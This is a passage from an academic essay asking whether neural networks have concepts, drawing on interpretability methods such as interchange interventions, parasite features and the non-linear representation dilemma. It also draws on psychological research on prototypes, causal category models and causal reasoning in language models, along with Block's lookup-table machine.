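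For the concept SKUNK, the algorithm might contain a variable for the kind of animal in a story. If the base story is about a skunk and the source story is about a badger, replacing the right internal state from the base story with the one from the source story should make the network answer the next question as if the base story had been about a badger. High accuracy over many stories would be much better evidence of a causal role than a probe's success, because the swap changes what the network does.

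### Encoding a concept without expressing it

A network may represent a concept without mentioning it. Palit and colleagues give the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic remark and continues "The platform…", which a language model might reasonably follow with "removed". To test whether the model uses the same internal mechanisms to recognise the toxicity and to choose the word, they traced two circuits, which are sets of connected features that contribute to a result.

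The study, from August 2026, covered toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. For each concept, the researchers trained a linear probe whose score measures how far the model's activations extend along the concept's direction. They then used a transcoder, a second network that reproduces part of a model's computation with sparse features, to trace two circuits, one made up of the features that contributed to the probe's score and the other of those that contributed to the next word. Some features belonged to only one circuit, and others belonged to both. The researchers removed each group in turn. The table shows the probe's score after each removal in Gemma-2-2B and how often the next word changed.

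| Concept | Score before | Probe-only features removed | Output-only features removed | Shared features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

Palit and colleagues conclude that encoding a concept and generating text use separate circuits, which they also describe as separate circuits for knowing and saying. The results for toxicity and sentiment fit this conclusion fairly well. The truthfulness results support it less, because removing the probe-only features changed a quarter of the next words and reduced the score by less than a third.

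The separation is less surprising given that the researchers sorted the features by which result they contributed to, so we would expect the probe-only features to have little effect on the next word. There were also about two to four times as many output-only features as probe-only ones, so removing the output-only features had more scope to change the output. The shared features also mattered a lot, and for toxicity and truthfulness, removing them lowered the probe's score more than removing the probe-only features did.

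The results for reasoning are hard to interpret because the probe's score was negative even before any features were removed, meaning that the prompts pointed away from reasoning by the probe's measure. In a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, the toxicity results were similar. The truthfulness probe, however, was right only 55 per cent of the time, and removing its exclusive features had almost no effect on its score.

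A more basic problem with treating the probe-only features as what the model knows is that they may not affect what it writes. If removing them changes only a probe's score, they resemble the extra gender neuron. The model might use them later, for example if someone asks whether the quoted remark was offensive, but the experiment measured only the next word. To show that these features have the kind of causal role that concepts need, researchers would have to find an output that depends on them. Removing the shared features affected both the probe's score and the next word, so those features already meet this requirement.

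### When an intervention creates the effect it finds

An intervention can produce an effect that has no counterpart in the network's normal operation. Suppose the language model with the gender neuron also has a direction for grammatical number, and writes "is" when the value along it is negative and "are" when it is positive. We can write each state as a pair (gender, number). A sentence about a man gives (−1, −0.5) and one about a woman gives (1, −0.5). Both subjects are singular, so the model writes "is" for both.

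Now suppose an alignment map picks out the diagonal direction, halfway between gender and number. A swap along this direction replaces the sum of the two values and keeps their difference. The sum is −1.5 for the man and 0.5 for the woman. If we give the man's sentence the woman's sum, its state becomes (0, 0.5). The number value is now positive, so the model writes "are". The swap makes it look as if the subject's gender controls the verb, although the gender neuron has no outgoing connections.

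Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It connects one direction that separates the inputs to another that changes the output, even if the network never connects the two. They prove that a linear map can always make such a connection under three fairly mild conditions: one direction must separate the two kinds of input, another must control the output, and the inputs must form tight enough groups. They also trained a map that made gender appear to control the verb in the language model Pythia-1b.

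A more worrying example involved a hypothesis that researchers had taken seriously. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and an earlier benchmark had suggested that language models might also compute a separate carry. If Llama 3.1 8B does, replacing its carry state for 27 + 64 with the "no carry" state from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Rotations hadn't found such a state, but a slightly more flexible linear map did, and swaps with this map produced the predicted changes.

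The researchers then removed the two-dimensional part of the activations that contained the supposed carry. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, and removing random two-dimensional parts left it at 99.1 per cent on average. The method could also make the carry appear to control the addition of numbers other than ten. The model evidently wasn't using this state to carry in any ordinary sense, though Sutter and colleagues note that models can sometimes compensate for a removed part.

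Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described a related illusion in 2024. In their version, the direction that changes the output is inactive on ordinary inputs, but a swap can activate it and open a pathway that the network never normally uses. The direction that separates the inputs has no effect on the output by itself, so neither direction explains the network's normal behaviour.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a swap can use a direction that later layers ignore without being misleading, because a network's real representation of something may lie partly along such a direction. Grant and colleagues later distinguished harmless changes, which only affect what later layers ignore, from pernicious ones, which push the network into unfamiliar states that affect its output. This distinction seems right, but the gender example shows that unfamiliarity isn't a complete test, because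 a parasite feature may put the network in a state that it otherwise enters only with other inputs.

Researchers can reduce these errors somewhat by combining the tests. With a swap, they may find a causal role that doesn't exist, and with a removal, they may miss a real one because of backups. If a state passes both tests at normal levels of activation, the claim that the network uses it is much stronger.

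### Matching almost any network to any algorithm

The alignment maps so far have been linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if a map can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
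- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some set of activations that would produce it.
- The network is large enough, and its layers come in the right order, to give each variable of the algorithm its own part of the network.
- The network solves the task.

The result applies to swaps between states that inputs actually produce. Roughly, it holds because each input produces unique activations. A sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from its activations, compute what the algorithm would output after a swap, and select activations that lead to that output. The map then performs the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

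The assumptions are not especially demanding. Sutter and colleagues show that before training, transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost certainly meet the assumption about different activations, if we ignore rounding. The assumption about outputs can fail in theory, but in practice language models with large vocabularies seem able to produce every word.

The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, so the researchers also tried to train such maps. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the two names recur in the same order or in reverse. With a non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent even in untrained models with random weights. The researchers could also match the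 algorithm to small trained models that couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model.

This creates the dilemma in the paper's title. If researchers allow any map, a perfect match is uninformative, but if they allow only linear maps, they may miss information that a network encodes non-linearly. For instance, small networks that repeat sequences of symbols use an activation's direction to encode a symbol and the activation's size to encode the symbol's position.

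The same paper contains a partial answer, because accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in the map's training data. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of a general way to read the order of names from the activations. A researcher who reports high accuracy should therefore show that it holds for new kinds of input, and should also report the same map's accuracy on an untrained copy of the network. The untrained copy serves the same purpose as the random labels in Hewitt and Liang's control task for probes.

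Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but deny that it makes causal abstraction useless. They argue that a network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense, because someone could use the maps to control it, but that few of the algorithms explain anything. A good explanation, in their view, should predict what the network will do in untested cases.

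Their example is a child who has to decide whether two pairs of things show the same relation, either sameness or difference. For example, a pair of identical shapes goes with a pair of identical faces. Suppose the child has an internal state for "these two faces match" and uses it in a general procedure for comparing pairs. If she can also tell up from down, she should be able to do the task with arrows instead of faces. If she can't, the state represents sameness only in some limited domain, or perhaps not at all. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that a rotation was enough to find this procedure in a network that had learned a similar task. They also cite evidence that states found with linear maps help predict whether a language model will handle new versions of a question, such as one about prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

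Judging maps by how well they predict new cases seems a better reply than banning non-linear maps. Parasite features show that a linear map isn't always safe, and networks may not encode everything linearly. Prediction gives a reason to prefer one map to another, however the maps are built. The drawback is that researchers have to decide how different the new cases should be.

We have to choose between algorithms anyway. Suppose a network follows the comparison procedure except that it treats one pair of different faces as the same. We would naturally call this a misrepresentation. But an algorithm with the error built in would match the network perfectly, and under that algorithm the network makes no mistake. This is the disjunction problem again, and choosing the algorithm with the higher interchange intervention accuracy gives the wrong answer. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the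 simpler algorithm may still be the better explanation, particularly if the wider system treats the odd response as an error and tends to correct it.

### What a concept does that a reflex doesn't

A reflex also has causes and effects. When a doctor taps someone below the kneecap, a nerve signal makes the leg kick. Blocking the signal stops the kick, and stimulating the nerve produces one. A network with a single skunk detector that triggers the output "danger" would pass similar tests, and an algorithm with one variable would match it perfectly. Few people would say on this basis that the reflex or the network has a concept. Functional-role theories of content face the same difficulty if they count every causal role.

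Unlike a reflex, which has a nearly fixed effect, a concept has effects that depend on what else the thinker has in mind. SKUNK leads to one answer when the question is about smell and another when it is about diet. To test for this, researchers could replace a skunk state with a badger state and ask several questions about the animal. The swap should change the answer to "What is it called in French?" but not the answer to "Is it a mammal?" If the same swap produced the right pattern of changed and unchanged answers over many questions, including ones not used to train the map, the state would be doing something that the simple detector can't do.

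Hoang and colleagues expected that a feature for Paris might have similar effects in different contexts, but found that single features rarely push the output in one direction. This makes them hard to use as simple controls, but a concept of Paris ought to have different effects in different contexts. Removing it should make "France" less likely when the question is about the country and "French" less likely when it is about the language. The value-like features, whose effects tended to lie in several directions, might work this way. To find out, researchers would have to check whether the direction of the effect matches the question.

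A concept also tends to have more varied causes than a reflex. A picture of a skunk, a description of one or the French word for skunk can all bring skunks to mind. The Golden Gate Bridge feature meets this condition well, since it responded to pictures and to many languages. Variety of causes isn't enough, though, because a smoke alarm with several kinds of sensor would have it too. The causes also have to lead to a single state that the rest of the system can use for many purposes.

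How varied the purposes must be is a matter of degree. The state that lets English speakers tell /r/ from /l/ is near the lower end, and a concept that met Evans's generality constraint would be near the upper end. Researchers can measure where a state falls by counting the questions on which a swap has the right effect, but the count doesn't determine how high it must be for the state to qualify as a concept.

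By this standard, the Golden Gate Bridge experiment made the feature act more like a reflex than a concept. Setting the feature to ten times its normal maximum led the chatbot to talk about the bridge whatever anyone asked. Evidence that the chatbot had the concept would have to come from the feature's effects at ordinary strength, when the bridge was relevant to only some questions.

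## Causal structure as knowledge contained in a concept

A network's skunk state could have the right effects on its answers to hundreds of questions even if the network has no information about why skunks have stripes. Researchers therefore need separate tests for causal content, which is a concept's information about causes and effects among features such as fur and smell. Psychologists have already devised some of these tests for people.

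### Prototypes, exemplars and theories

In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch proposed that people represent a category with a prototype, a summary of the features its members typically have. They decide whether an animal is a bird by checking how many of its features match the prototype, giving more weight to features that most birds share. Rosch and Carolyn Mervis found that people's typicality ratings closely follow the number of characteristic features an item has. This is why a canary seems a better example of a bird than a penguin does.

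Exemplar theories replace the summary with memories of particular examples. *Concepts and Categories* (Rips, Smith and Medin, 2012) explains that someone might recognise an unfamiliar heron as a bird because it resembles the flamingos and storks they remember. Memories of individual birds also preserve correlations that people notice but a summary loses, such as small birds being more likely to sing than large ones.

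Neither theory covers people's beliefs about why features go together. Most people know that sports cars have big engines and make a lot of noise, and that the engine makes the noise. On theory accounts, such beliefs are part of the concept or help to make it the concept it is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts* gives an example from Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin, in which a man at a party jumps into a swimming pool with his clothes on. The other guests will probably conclude that he is drunk because that would explain his behaviour, even though jumping into pools isn't typical of drunk people and the guests may never have seen one do it.

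People use causal beliefs, typical features and remembered examples on different occasions, so a test for causal content needs cases where causal beliefs lead to a different answer than the other two.

### The raccoon that looked like a skunk

Frank Keil created such cases by making an animal's appearance conflict with its origins. In one story, people dyed a raccoon black with a white stripe and operated on it so that it smelled like a skunk. Keil then asked children which animal it was. Five-year-olds thought it had become a skunk, seven-year-olds were more doubtful, and nine-year-olds were nearly sure that an animal couldn't change its kind in this way.

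He found the same pattern with an animal that looked and acted like a horse but turned out to have a cow's insides, cow parents and cow babies. Five-year-olds called it a horse, seven-year-olds were more likely to call it a cow, and adults almost always did.

The youngest children seem to have relied on something like a prototype, though not entirely. They thought putting an animal in a costume was less likely to change its kind than altering its insides, and children of every age strongly resisted the idea that an animal could become a plant.

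It is less clear that the older children were using causal beliefs. A child could get every answer right by following the rule that an animal is whatever its parents were, without any view about what produces stripes. Some participants mentioned parentage when Keil questioned them afterwards. Experiments by Susan Gelman and colleagues are better evidence of causal beliefs. Four- and five-year-olds judged that removing an animal's insides would stop it from behaving like its kind or belonging to it, but that removing its outside would make little difference. These children apparently believed that something inside an animal causes its behaviour.

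### Why causes can count for more than effects

People who know that one feature causes another often treat the cause as more important for category membership. Psychologists call this the causal status effect. Ahn and colleagues (2000) demonstrated it in *Causal status as a determinant of feature centrality*, using invented animals called Roobans. Roobans eat sweet fruit, which tends to give them sticky feet, which tend to let them climb trees. People thought an animal that had the other two features but didn't eat sweet fruit was the least likely to be a Rooban. An animal that lacked only sticky feet was more likely, and one that lacked only the ability to climb trees was the most likely.

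If people only counted features, they would treat these three animals alike, because each has two of the three features. The effect also appeared when people sorted examples into groups, but was weaker when they judged only how similar two things were. Ahn attributes the effect to people's assumption that a category has some deep underlying cause. An animal that flies without wings seems to work quite differently from a bird, but one that has wings and can't fly may just be an unusual bird.

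### A category as a causal model

Bob Rehder turned the idea of causal content into an exact theory. Rehder, in *Causal Categorization with Bayes Nets*, treats a category as a causal model, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects and a probability for each feature given its direct causes. To get the probability of a whole combination of features, we multiply these probabilities:

*P*(*v*₁, …, *v*ₙ) = *P*(*v*₁ | causes of *v*₁) × … × *P*(*v*ₙ | causes of *v*ₙ)

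According to Rehder's theory, people rate an item as a better member of a category the more likely the category's causal model is to produce the item's features.

The model has three kinds of parameter. A cause is present with probability *c*. When present, it brings about its effect with probability *m*, the causal strength. Something else may also bring about the effect, with background probability *b*. An effect is therefore absent only if both routes fail:

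*P*(effect | cause present) = 1 − (1 − *m*)(1 − *b*)

*P*(effect | cause absent) = *b*

Suppose 90 per cent of the members of a category carry a virus that causes fever and a runny nose, each with strength 0.8, and each symptom has a background probability of 0.1. A member has a fever with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82 if it has the virus, and 0.1 if it doesn't. The probability that a member has both symptoms but not the virus is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. The probability that it has the virus and a runny nose but no fever is 0.9 × 0.18 × 0.82, or about 0.13.

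We can compare this with a model in which the features are independent but have the same overall rates. Fever and a runny nose each occur in 74.8 per cent of cases (0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.1).

| Virus | Fever | Runny nose | Causal model | Independent features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.605 | 0.504 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.133 | 0.170 |
| yes | no | no | 0.029 | 0.057 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.001 | 0.056 |
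| no | no | no | 0.081 | 0.006 |

The two models' predictions differ most for cases without the virus. If the features are independent, having both symptoms is almost nine times as likely as having neither, but in the causal model, having neither is 81 times as likely as having both. A researcher could test for causal knowledge by teaching a person or a network about the category and asking which of these two cases is the better example. The answer doesn't depend on how they use a rating scale, and a person or network that just counts typical features will wrongly choose the case with both symptoms.

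### People's ratings of invented categories

Rehder tested the theory on 108 undergraduates, using invented categories such as Lake Victoria Shrimp. Each category had four features, such as a long-lasting flight response. One group learned that the first feature caused the other three, another learned that the first three each caused the fourth, and a control group learned nothing about causes. Everyone then rated all 16 combinations of features from 0 to 100.

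In the group with a single cause, an animal with all three effects but not the cause got an average rating of 39, compared with 68 in the control group. An animal with none of the four features got 60. People therefore rated an animal with no typical features higher than one with three, as the causal model predicts.

The group with several causes treated one cause as enough to explain the effect. When the effect was present without any of its causes, the average rating was 26. Adding one cause raised it by about 30 points, and each further cause added about 17.

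Marsh and Ahn (2006), in *The Role of Causal Status versus Inter-Feature Links in Feature Weighting*, objected that the wording of Rehder's experiments had distorted the results. When an animal lacked a feature, Rehder described it as "normal" in that respect, for example as having a normal flight response. People may have taken this to mean normal for that kind of animal. Marsh and Ahn repeated the test with 72 students, half of whom read about opposite values instead, such as thin blood where the typical animal had thick blood. With four features in a causal chain, the average rating for an animal with none of them was 71 in the "normal" version and 7 in the opposite-value version.

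The version with opposite values also produced a clear causal status effect. An animal that lacked only the first cause received a rating of 51, and the ratings rose along the chain to 69 for an animal that lacked only the final effect.

The objection casts doubt on the high ratings for animals with none of the features. But opposite values also have a drawback, since most theories would predict a low rating for an animal with thin blood and an underactive immune system. Such an animal is as different as possible from one with thick blood and a hyperactive immune system.

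The causal status effect is also less of a challenge to causal models than this dispute suggests. For one cause and one effect, the model gives these probabilities:

*P*(cause without effect) = *c*(1 − *m*)(1 − *b*)

*P*(effect without cause) = (1 − *c*)*b*

With the values from the virus example, these are 0.162 and 0.01, so an animal without the cause should seem much worse, as Ahn found. If the causal strength rises to 0.99, the first figure falls to 0.008 and the difference almost disappears. Stronger causal links should therefore weaken the causal status effect in this case, and *Causal status and coherence in causal-based categorization* (2010) reports that they did. Similarly, in *The Development of Causal Categorization*, when the causal links never failed, adults mainly considered whether a combination of features fitted them, but when the links were only probable, adults gave causes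 extra weight.

### Which way the arrows point

Ratings of the virus cases can't show that someone knows what causes what. A model in which fever causes the virus, and the virus causes a runny nose, can assign every combination of features the same probability as a model in which the virus causes both symptoms. Someone who had only memorised how often the features occur together would also give the right ratings.

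To tell these possibilities apart, researchers can ask what would happen if someone changed one of the features. (This is an intervention on the thing in the world, not on a network's activations.) Finding that a patient has no fever lowers the probability of the virus from 0.9 to 0.64, because a missing fever is evidence against it. Giving every patient a drug that prevents fever leaves the probability at 0.9, since the drug doesn't remove the virus. Writing do(*x*) for an intervention that makes *x* true, we get

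*P*(virus | no fever) = 0.64

*P*(virus | do(no fever)) = 0.9

If fever caused the virus, both figures would be 0.64. Keil's raccoon story is an informal test of the same kind, because dyeing an animal changes its stripes without changing whatever normally produces them.

### Causal judgements in people and language models

The direction of causation also affects judgements about an effect with two possible causes. Suppose a virus and pollen can each cause a runny nose. If someone has a runny nose, learning that they were exposed to pollen makes the virus less likely, because the pollen already explains the symptom. This is called explaining away. With a prior probability of 0.5 for each cause and the same strengths as before, the probability of the virus given a runny nose is 0.89 without pollen exposure and 0.54 with it.

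*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models on questions that Rehder and Michael Waldmann had earlier put to 48 undergraduates. In one version, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility, and the question is how likely one of these is, given information about the others. To limit the influence of prior beliefs, other versions reversed some of the claims, so that high urbanisation caused low mobility.

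All four models judged the effect more likely when more of its causes were present. GPT-4o showed the strongest explaining away, followed by Claude 3 Opus and then people. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro showed the opposite pattern, judging that the presence of one cause made the other more likely. The researchers fitted a causal model to each set of answers. The fitted predictions correlated at 0.89 with Claude's answers and 0.88 with GPT-4o's, compared with 0.78 for people and 0.67 for Gemini Pro. People's answers were less extreme, perhaps partly because people answered with a slider that started at 50.

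In a follow-up, *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) tested more than 20 models on the same questions. They measured explaining away as the probability of one cause when the other is absent minus its probability when the other is present. The difference was about 0.1 for people and much larger for most of the models. Most models also treated the two causes as independent when they had no information about the effect, whereas people thought one cause made the other more likely. Irrelevant text in the prompt weakened explaining away in many models, but reasoning step by step largely restored it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, since superseded, gave nearly the same pattern of answers in all eight versions of the test.

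These results don't establish that the models have better causal knowledge than people. The models answered as if the stated causes were almost sufficient for the effect and little else could produce it, while people allowed more for unmentioned causes. The instructions didn't specify whether to consider unmentioned causes, and *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (2025) notes that doing so is sometimes appropriate. Most real symptoms and social trends have causes that a short description leaves out. People might also have suspected that some unmentioned factor made both stated causes more likely, in which case they would have been right not to treat the two causes as independent.

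### Repeating what people have written

A model trained on thousands of sentences saying that viruses cause fevers can repeat the claim without using it to infer anything. The 2025 results suggest that the models did use what they had learned in training. When the researchers estimated the strength each model assigned to the two causes, the strengths differed by at least 0.45 on average, compared with 0.12 for people. The instructions gave no reason to treat the causes differently, so the models probably used outside information about economics, weather and society.

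In the 2026 study, some prompts replaced the names of the variables with random strings, as in "High u8jzPde0Ig causes weak epfJBd0Kh8". No one had written about these variables before, so a model that still explained away couldn't have been repeating a familiar claim about them. It might have learned the general pattern from statistics textbooks, as students do, but applying that pattern to new variables is a large part of causal reasoning. Dettki and colleagues had no human answers to these prompts, so we can't compare the models with people on them.

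A prompt that uses random strings supplies all the causal information, so a correct answer shows that a model can reason from causal claims, not that its concept of a skunk contains any. To test the content of a familiar concept without rewarding repetition, researchers could ask about an unfamiliar change. For example, they could ask whether an adult skunk would still spray, and whether its young would have stripes, if a vet gave it a drug that stopped its fur from producing black pigment. A model that answers a wide range of such questions correctly probably has information about what produces each feature, because a list of typical features wouldn't be enough. Researchers would still have to intervene on the network's activations to find out whether its skunk state gives it access to that information.

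### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent that performs well under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment.

In their set-up, the environment is a set of variables linked by cause and effect. The agent may observe some of them, then makes a decision and receives a utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is. Its regret is the difference between the best expected utility possible and the expected utility it achieves. The changes are interventions that alter a variable's value in a fixed way, such as preventing every fever, and mixtures in which different interventions happen with known probabilities. The agent knows what has changed but can't practise under the new conditions. The theorem assumes that:

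- The agent has low regret under all of these interventions and mixtures.
- The decision doesn't influence the variables that determine the utility. Predicting whether a patient has a fever meets this condition, but treating the fever doesn't.
- The best decision depends on the environment, so the agent can't succeed by always doing the same thing.
- The environment isn't a rare, finely balanced exception. For example, one variable might change only how widely another varies, leaving the expected utility of every decision the same.

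If the agent's regret is zero, its decisions are enough to work out the causal links and probabilities for every variable that directly or indirectly affects the utility. If its regret is small, its decisions give an approximate model that may miss weak links and whose error grows in proportion to the regret.

The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the agent's best decision changes. As a simple example, suppose an agent scores 1 for correctly predicting whether a patient has a fever and 0 otherwise. Let *p* be the probability of fever when someone gives the patient the virus. With probability *q*, an intervention prevents the fever, and otherwise someone gives the patient the virus. The patient then has a fever with probability (1 − *q*)*p*, so an ideal agent predicts a fever until this falls below 0.5. If the agent switches its prediction at *q* = 0.39, then 0.61*p* = 0.5, and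 *p* is about 0.82.

Researchers can do the same for patients without the virus, this time mixing in an intervention that causes a fever. If the agent switches when the probability of this intervention is about 0.44, the probability of fever without the virus must be about 0.1. This differs from the 0.82 for patients with the virus, so the virus causes fever. Researchers can recover both probabilities from the agent's predictions alone. If the agent had a regret of up to 0.02, it might switch slightly early or late, and the estimate of 0.82 could be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.84.

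Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. To assess the patients well without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

For concept possession, the theorem's main limitation is that an agent counts as having "learned a causal model" if someone could reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions. An enormous table listing the best decision for every possible change would qualify, although it might contain no reusable representation of fever or the virus. The theorem is therefore more helpful to people who think concepts are abilities than to those who think they are representations.

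The theorem also assumes an agent that performs well under every possible change to every relevant variable, which no real system does. Richens and Everitt expect agents that can handle fewer changes to have learned part of the causal model. They also think the theorem could be extended to decisions that affect the environment, which they excluded mainly to simplify the proofs. Later work on related questions includes *General agents contain world models* (2025) and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026).

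Freiesleben argues in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that current networks don't learn causal mechanisms, because they learn a single probability distribution and use effects and accidental correlations as readily as causes. This is compatible with the theorem, which applies only to agents that can handle many distributions. Data from one distribution usually isn't enough to tell which of two correlated variables causes the other. Freiesleben's argument seems right for a classifier that recognises wolves by the snow behind them. It is less convincing for language models, because their training text includes many reports of what happened when someone intervened, for example by giving a patient a drug.

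### Concepts without causes

A number's evenness has no causes or effects. Someone can have the concept EVEN NUMBER by knowing that even numbers are divisible by two, so not every concept requires causal content.

Knowledge of causal structure might still be required for concepts of animals, diseases and other things with causes. But a five-year-old who says that the dyed raccoon is now a skunk seems to disagree with a nine-year-old about raccoons, which she couldn't do without the concept RACCOON. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which someone has read about the Higgs boson in a newspaper. Like Putnam with his elms, this person knows very little about the Higgs boson but can apparently still think about it.

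Defenders of theory accounts can reply that even a sketchy causal understanding is enough, and that most people's understanding of familiar things is sketchy too. This makes the requirement easier to accept but much less useful as a test, since almost any system that can discuss the Higgs boson will meet it. The psychologist Susan Carey instead ties concepts to about a dozen broad theories, in areas such as biology and psychology, so not every concept needs its own theory.

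*Concepts and Cognitive Science* (Laurence and Margolis, 1999) proposes that a concept is a representation without internal structure that is linked to several kinds of information. On this view, a thinker's causal beliefs about skunks can be part of her conception of them, and she can revise those beliefs without losing the concept SKUNK. This fits the disagreement between the children better than a strict requirement of causal knowledge does. Causal content would then be typical of concepts like SKUNK, and finding it in a network would be evidence of a rich conception.

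A more general requirement, which also covers numbers, may be knowing which of a concept's features depend on which others. Sloman, Love and Ahn (1997), in *Feature Centrality and Conceptual Coherence*, point out that it is harder to imagine a robin that doesn't eat than one that doesn't chirp. They explain such differences by how central a feature is in a network of dependencies, which needn't be causal. For example, every even number written in base ten ends in 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, but this depends on the base. In base three, we write four as 11. Someone who understands this dependency will say that four is still even, just as Keil's older children said that the dyed raccoon was still a raccoon.

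## Whether passing all three tests would amount to having a concept

A system can pass any one of the three tests while failing the other two, although some examples of this depend on which theory of content is right.

### Passing one test and failing the others

Suppose an engineer adds a unit to an animal classifier that is active for every skunk and nothing else, but gives the unit no outgoing connections. It discriminates perfectly but has no effects, like the extra gender neuron that Sutter and colleagues described. It also contains no information about why skunks have stripes. On a purely informational theory the unit is about skunks, but on most other theories it is not, because the network never uses it. In a less artificial case that Beckmann and Queloz discuss, a climate model may have no variable for jet streams, yet a suitable classifier could find them in the model's numbers.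 Few people would say that the climate model understands what a jet stream is.

A state in a damaged network could pass only the test for aboutness. Suppose training produces a direction that detects skunks well, but then its inputs are replaced with noise and its outgoing connections are cut. The direction no longer discriminates skunks from other things or affects anything, so it fails the other two tests. On a teleosemantic theory, it still has the function of detecting skunks, just as a broken smoke alarm still has the function of detecting smoke, and if it becomes active for a teapot, it misrepresents the teapot. A functional-role theorist would say that it stopped being about skunks when it lost its connections.

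Causal structure can also occur alone. A short program can implement Rehder's kind of causal model, with variables A, B and C standing for a virus and the fever and runny nose it causes. The program calculates that finding B absent makes A less likely, whereas preventing B doesn't. Changing A also changes the program's results for B and C. But the program receives no information about patients, so it can't identify who is infected. The same numbers could describe a flat battery that causes dim headlights and a weak horn, and nothing inside the program makes A about a virus.

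The tests are therefore only partly independent. The program has the form of causal knowledge, but it can't have causal knowledge of viruses unless something makes A about viruses. Causal role overlaps with discriminability, because a state's causal role includes its causes as well as its effects. If skunks reliably activate a state and other things don't, the state already has half of the causal role we would expect of SKUNK, the half that consists of its causes.

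Researchers can combine the tests to check whether a model's error is a misrepresentation, as Millière and Buckner (2026) describe in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Suppose a sentence has a singular subject and the model writes a plural verb. Researchers can use a probe to check whether the model's internal state encodes "plural", then push the state towards "singular". If the model now writes a singular verb, the original error probably came from a false representation of the subject. This inference assumes that the state is supposed to track the subject's number, and a theory of content has to supply that assumption. Without it, the state might just be one step in the process that produces the verb, and so couldn't be right or wrong about anything.

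### Answers from a list

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine that gives sensible answers without any intelligence. Programmers first list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the person replies, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

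Block thinks this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly, but that is no evidence that he is good at chess.

One objection is that no one could build the machine. Block's rough estimate is that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, so if an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. This seems right, but someone who wants a practical test for real networks has less reason to worry about such a machine. The blog post *in support of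 behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) introduces a paper arguing that no memorising machine can pass the Turing Test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Actual language models aren't lookup tables. Millière and Buckner point out that they memorise some passages word for word, but can memorise only so much and also produce text that wasn't in their training data.

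Block's machine would pass any version of the three tests that relied only on conversation. It could classify animals from descriptions, correct its own mistakes and explain what would happen to a skunk whose fur couldn't produce black pigment. Passing all three such tests is therefore not enough to have a concept, at least if concepts are representations.

Block's machine would do worse if researchers looked inside. Its only internal state is its place in the list, and conversations about skunks are scattered over an enormous number of places, so there is no single skunk state to replace with a badger state. Researchers could still construct a map pairing each place in a skunk conversation with a suitable place in a badger conversation, as the theorem of Sutter and colleagues would suggest. But the map would be about as large as the list, and it wouldn't help predict exchanges it didn't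 already contain. If researchers accept only maps that predict new cases, the machine fails the test for causal role.

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example that would be easy to build. A program called LOOK-UP stores measurements of how far an object falls in various times. Another, EQUATION, calculates the distance as ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. On an imaginary test, LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent of the answers right, while EQUATION gets 76 per cent because it ignores air resistance. Someone who thinks that performance on this test constitutes understanding should say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better, but someone who treats performance as evidence of understanding can prefer EQUATION, because it represents how distance depends on time.

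Even someone who thinks that understanding is an ability can prefer EQUATION to LOOK-UP, because LOOK-UP can't answer for a time that isn't in its table. The example therefore doesn't settle whether a concept is an ability or a representation. It shows that people who favour abilities need to specify which untested cases the ability covers.

### Recombination and narrow domains

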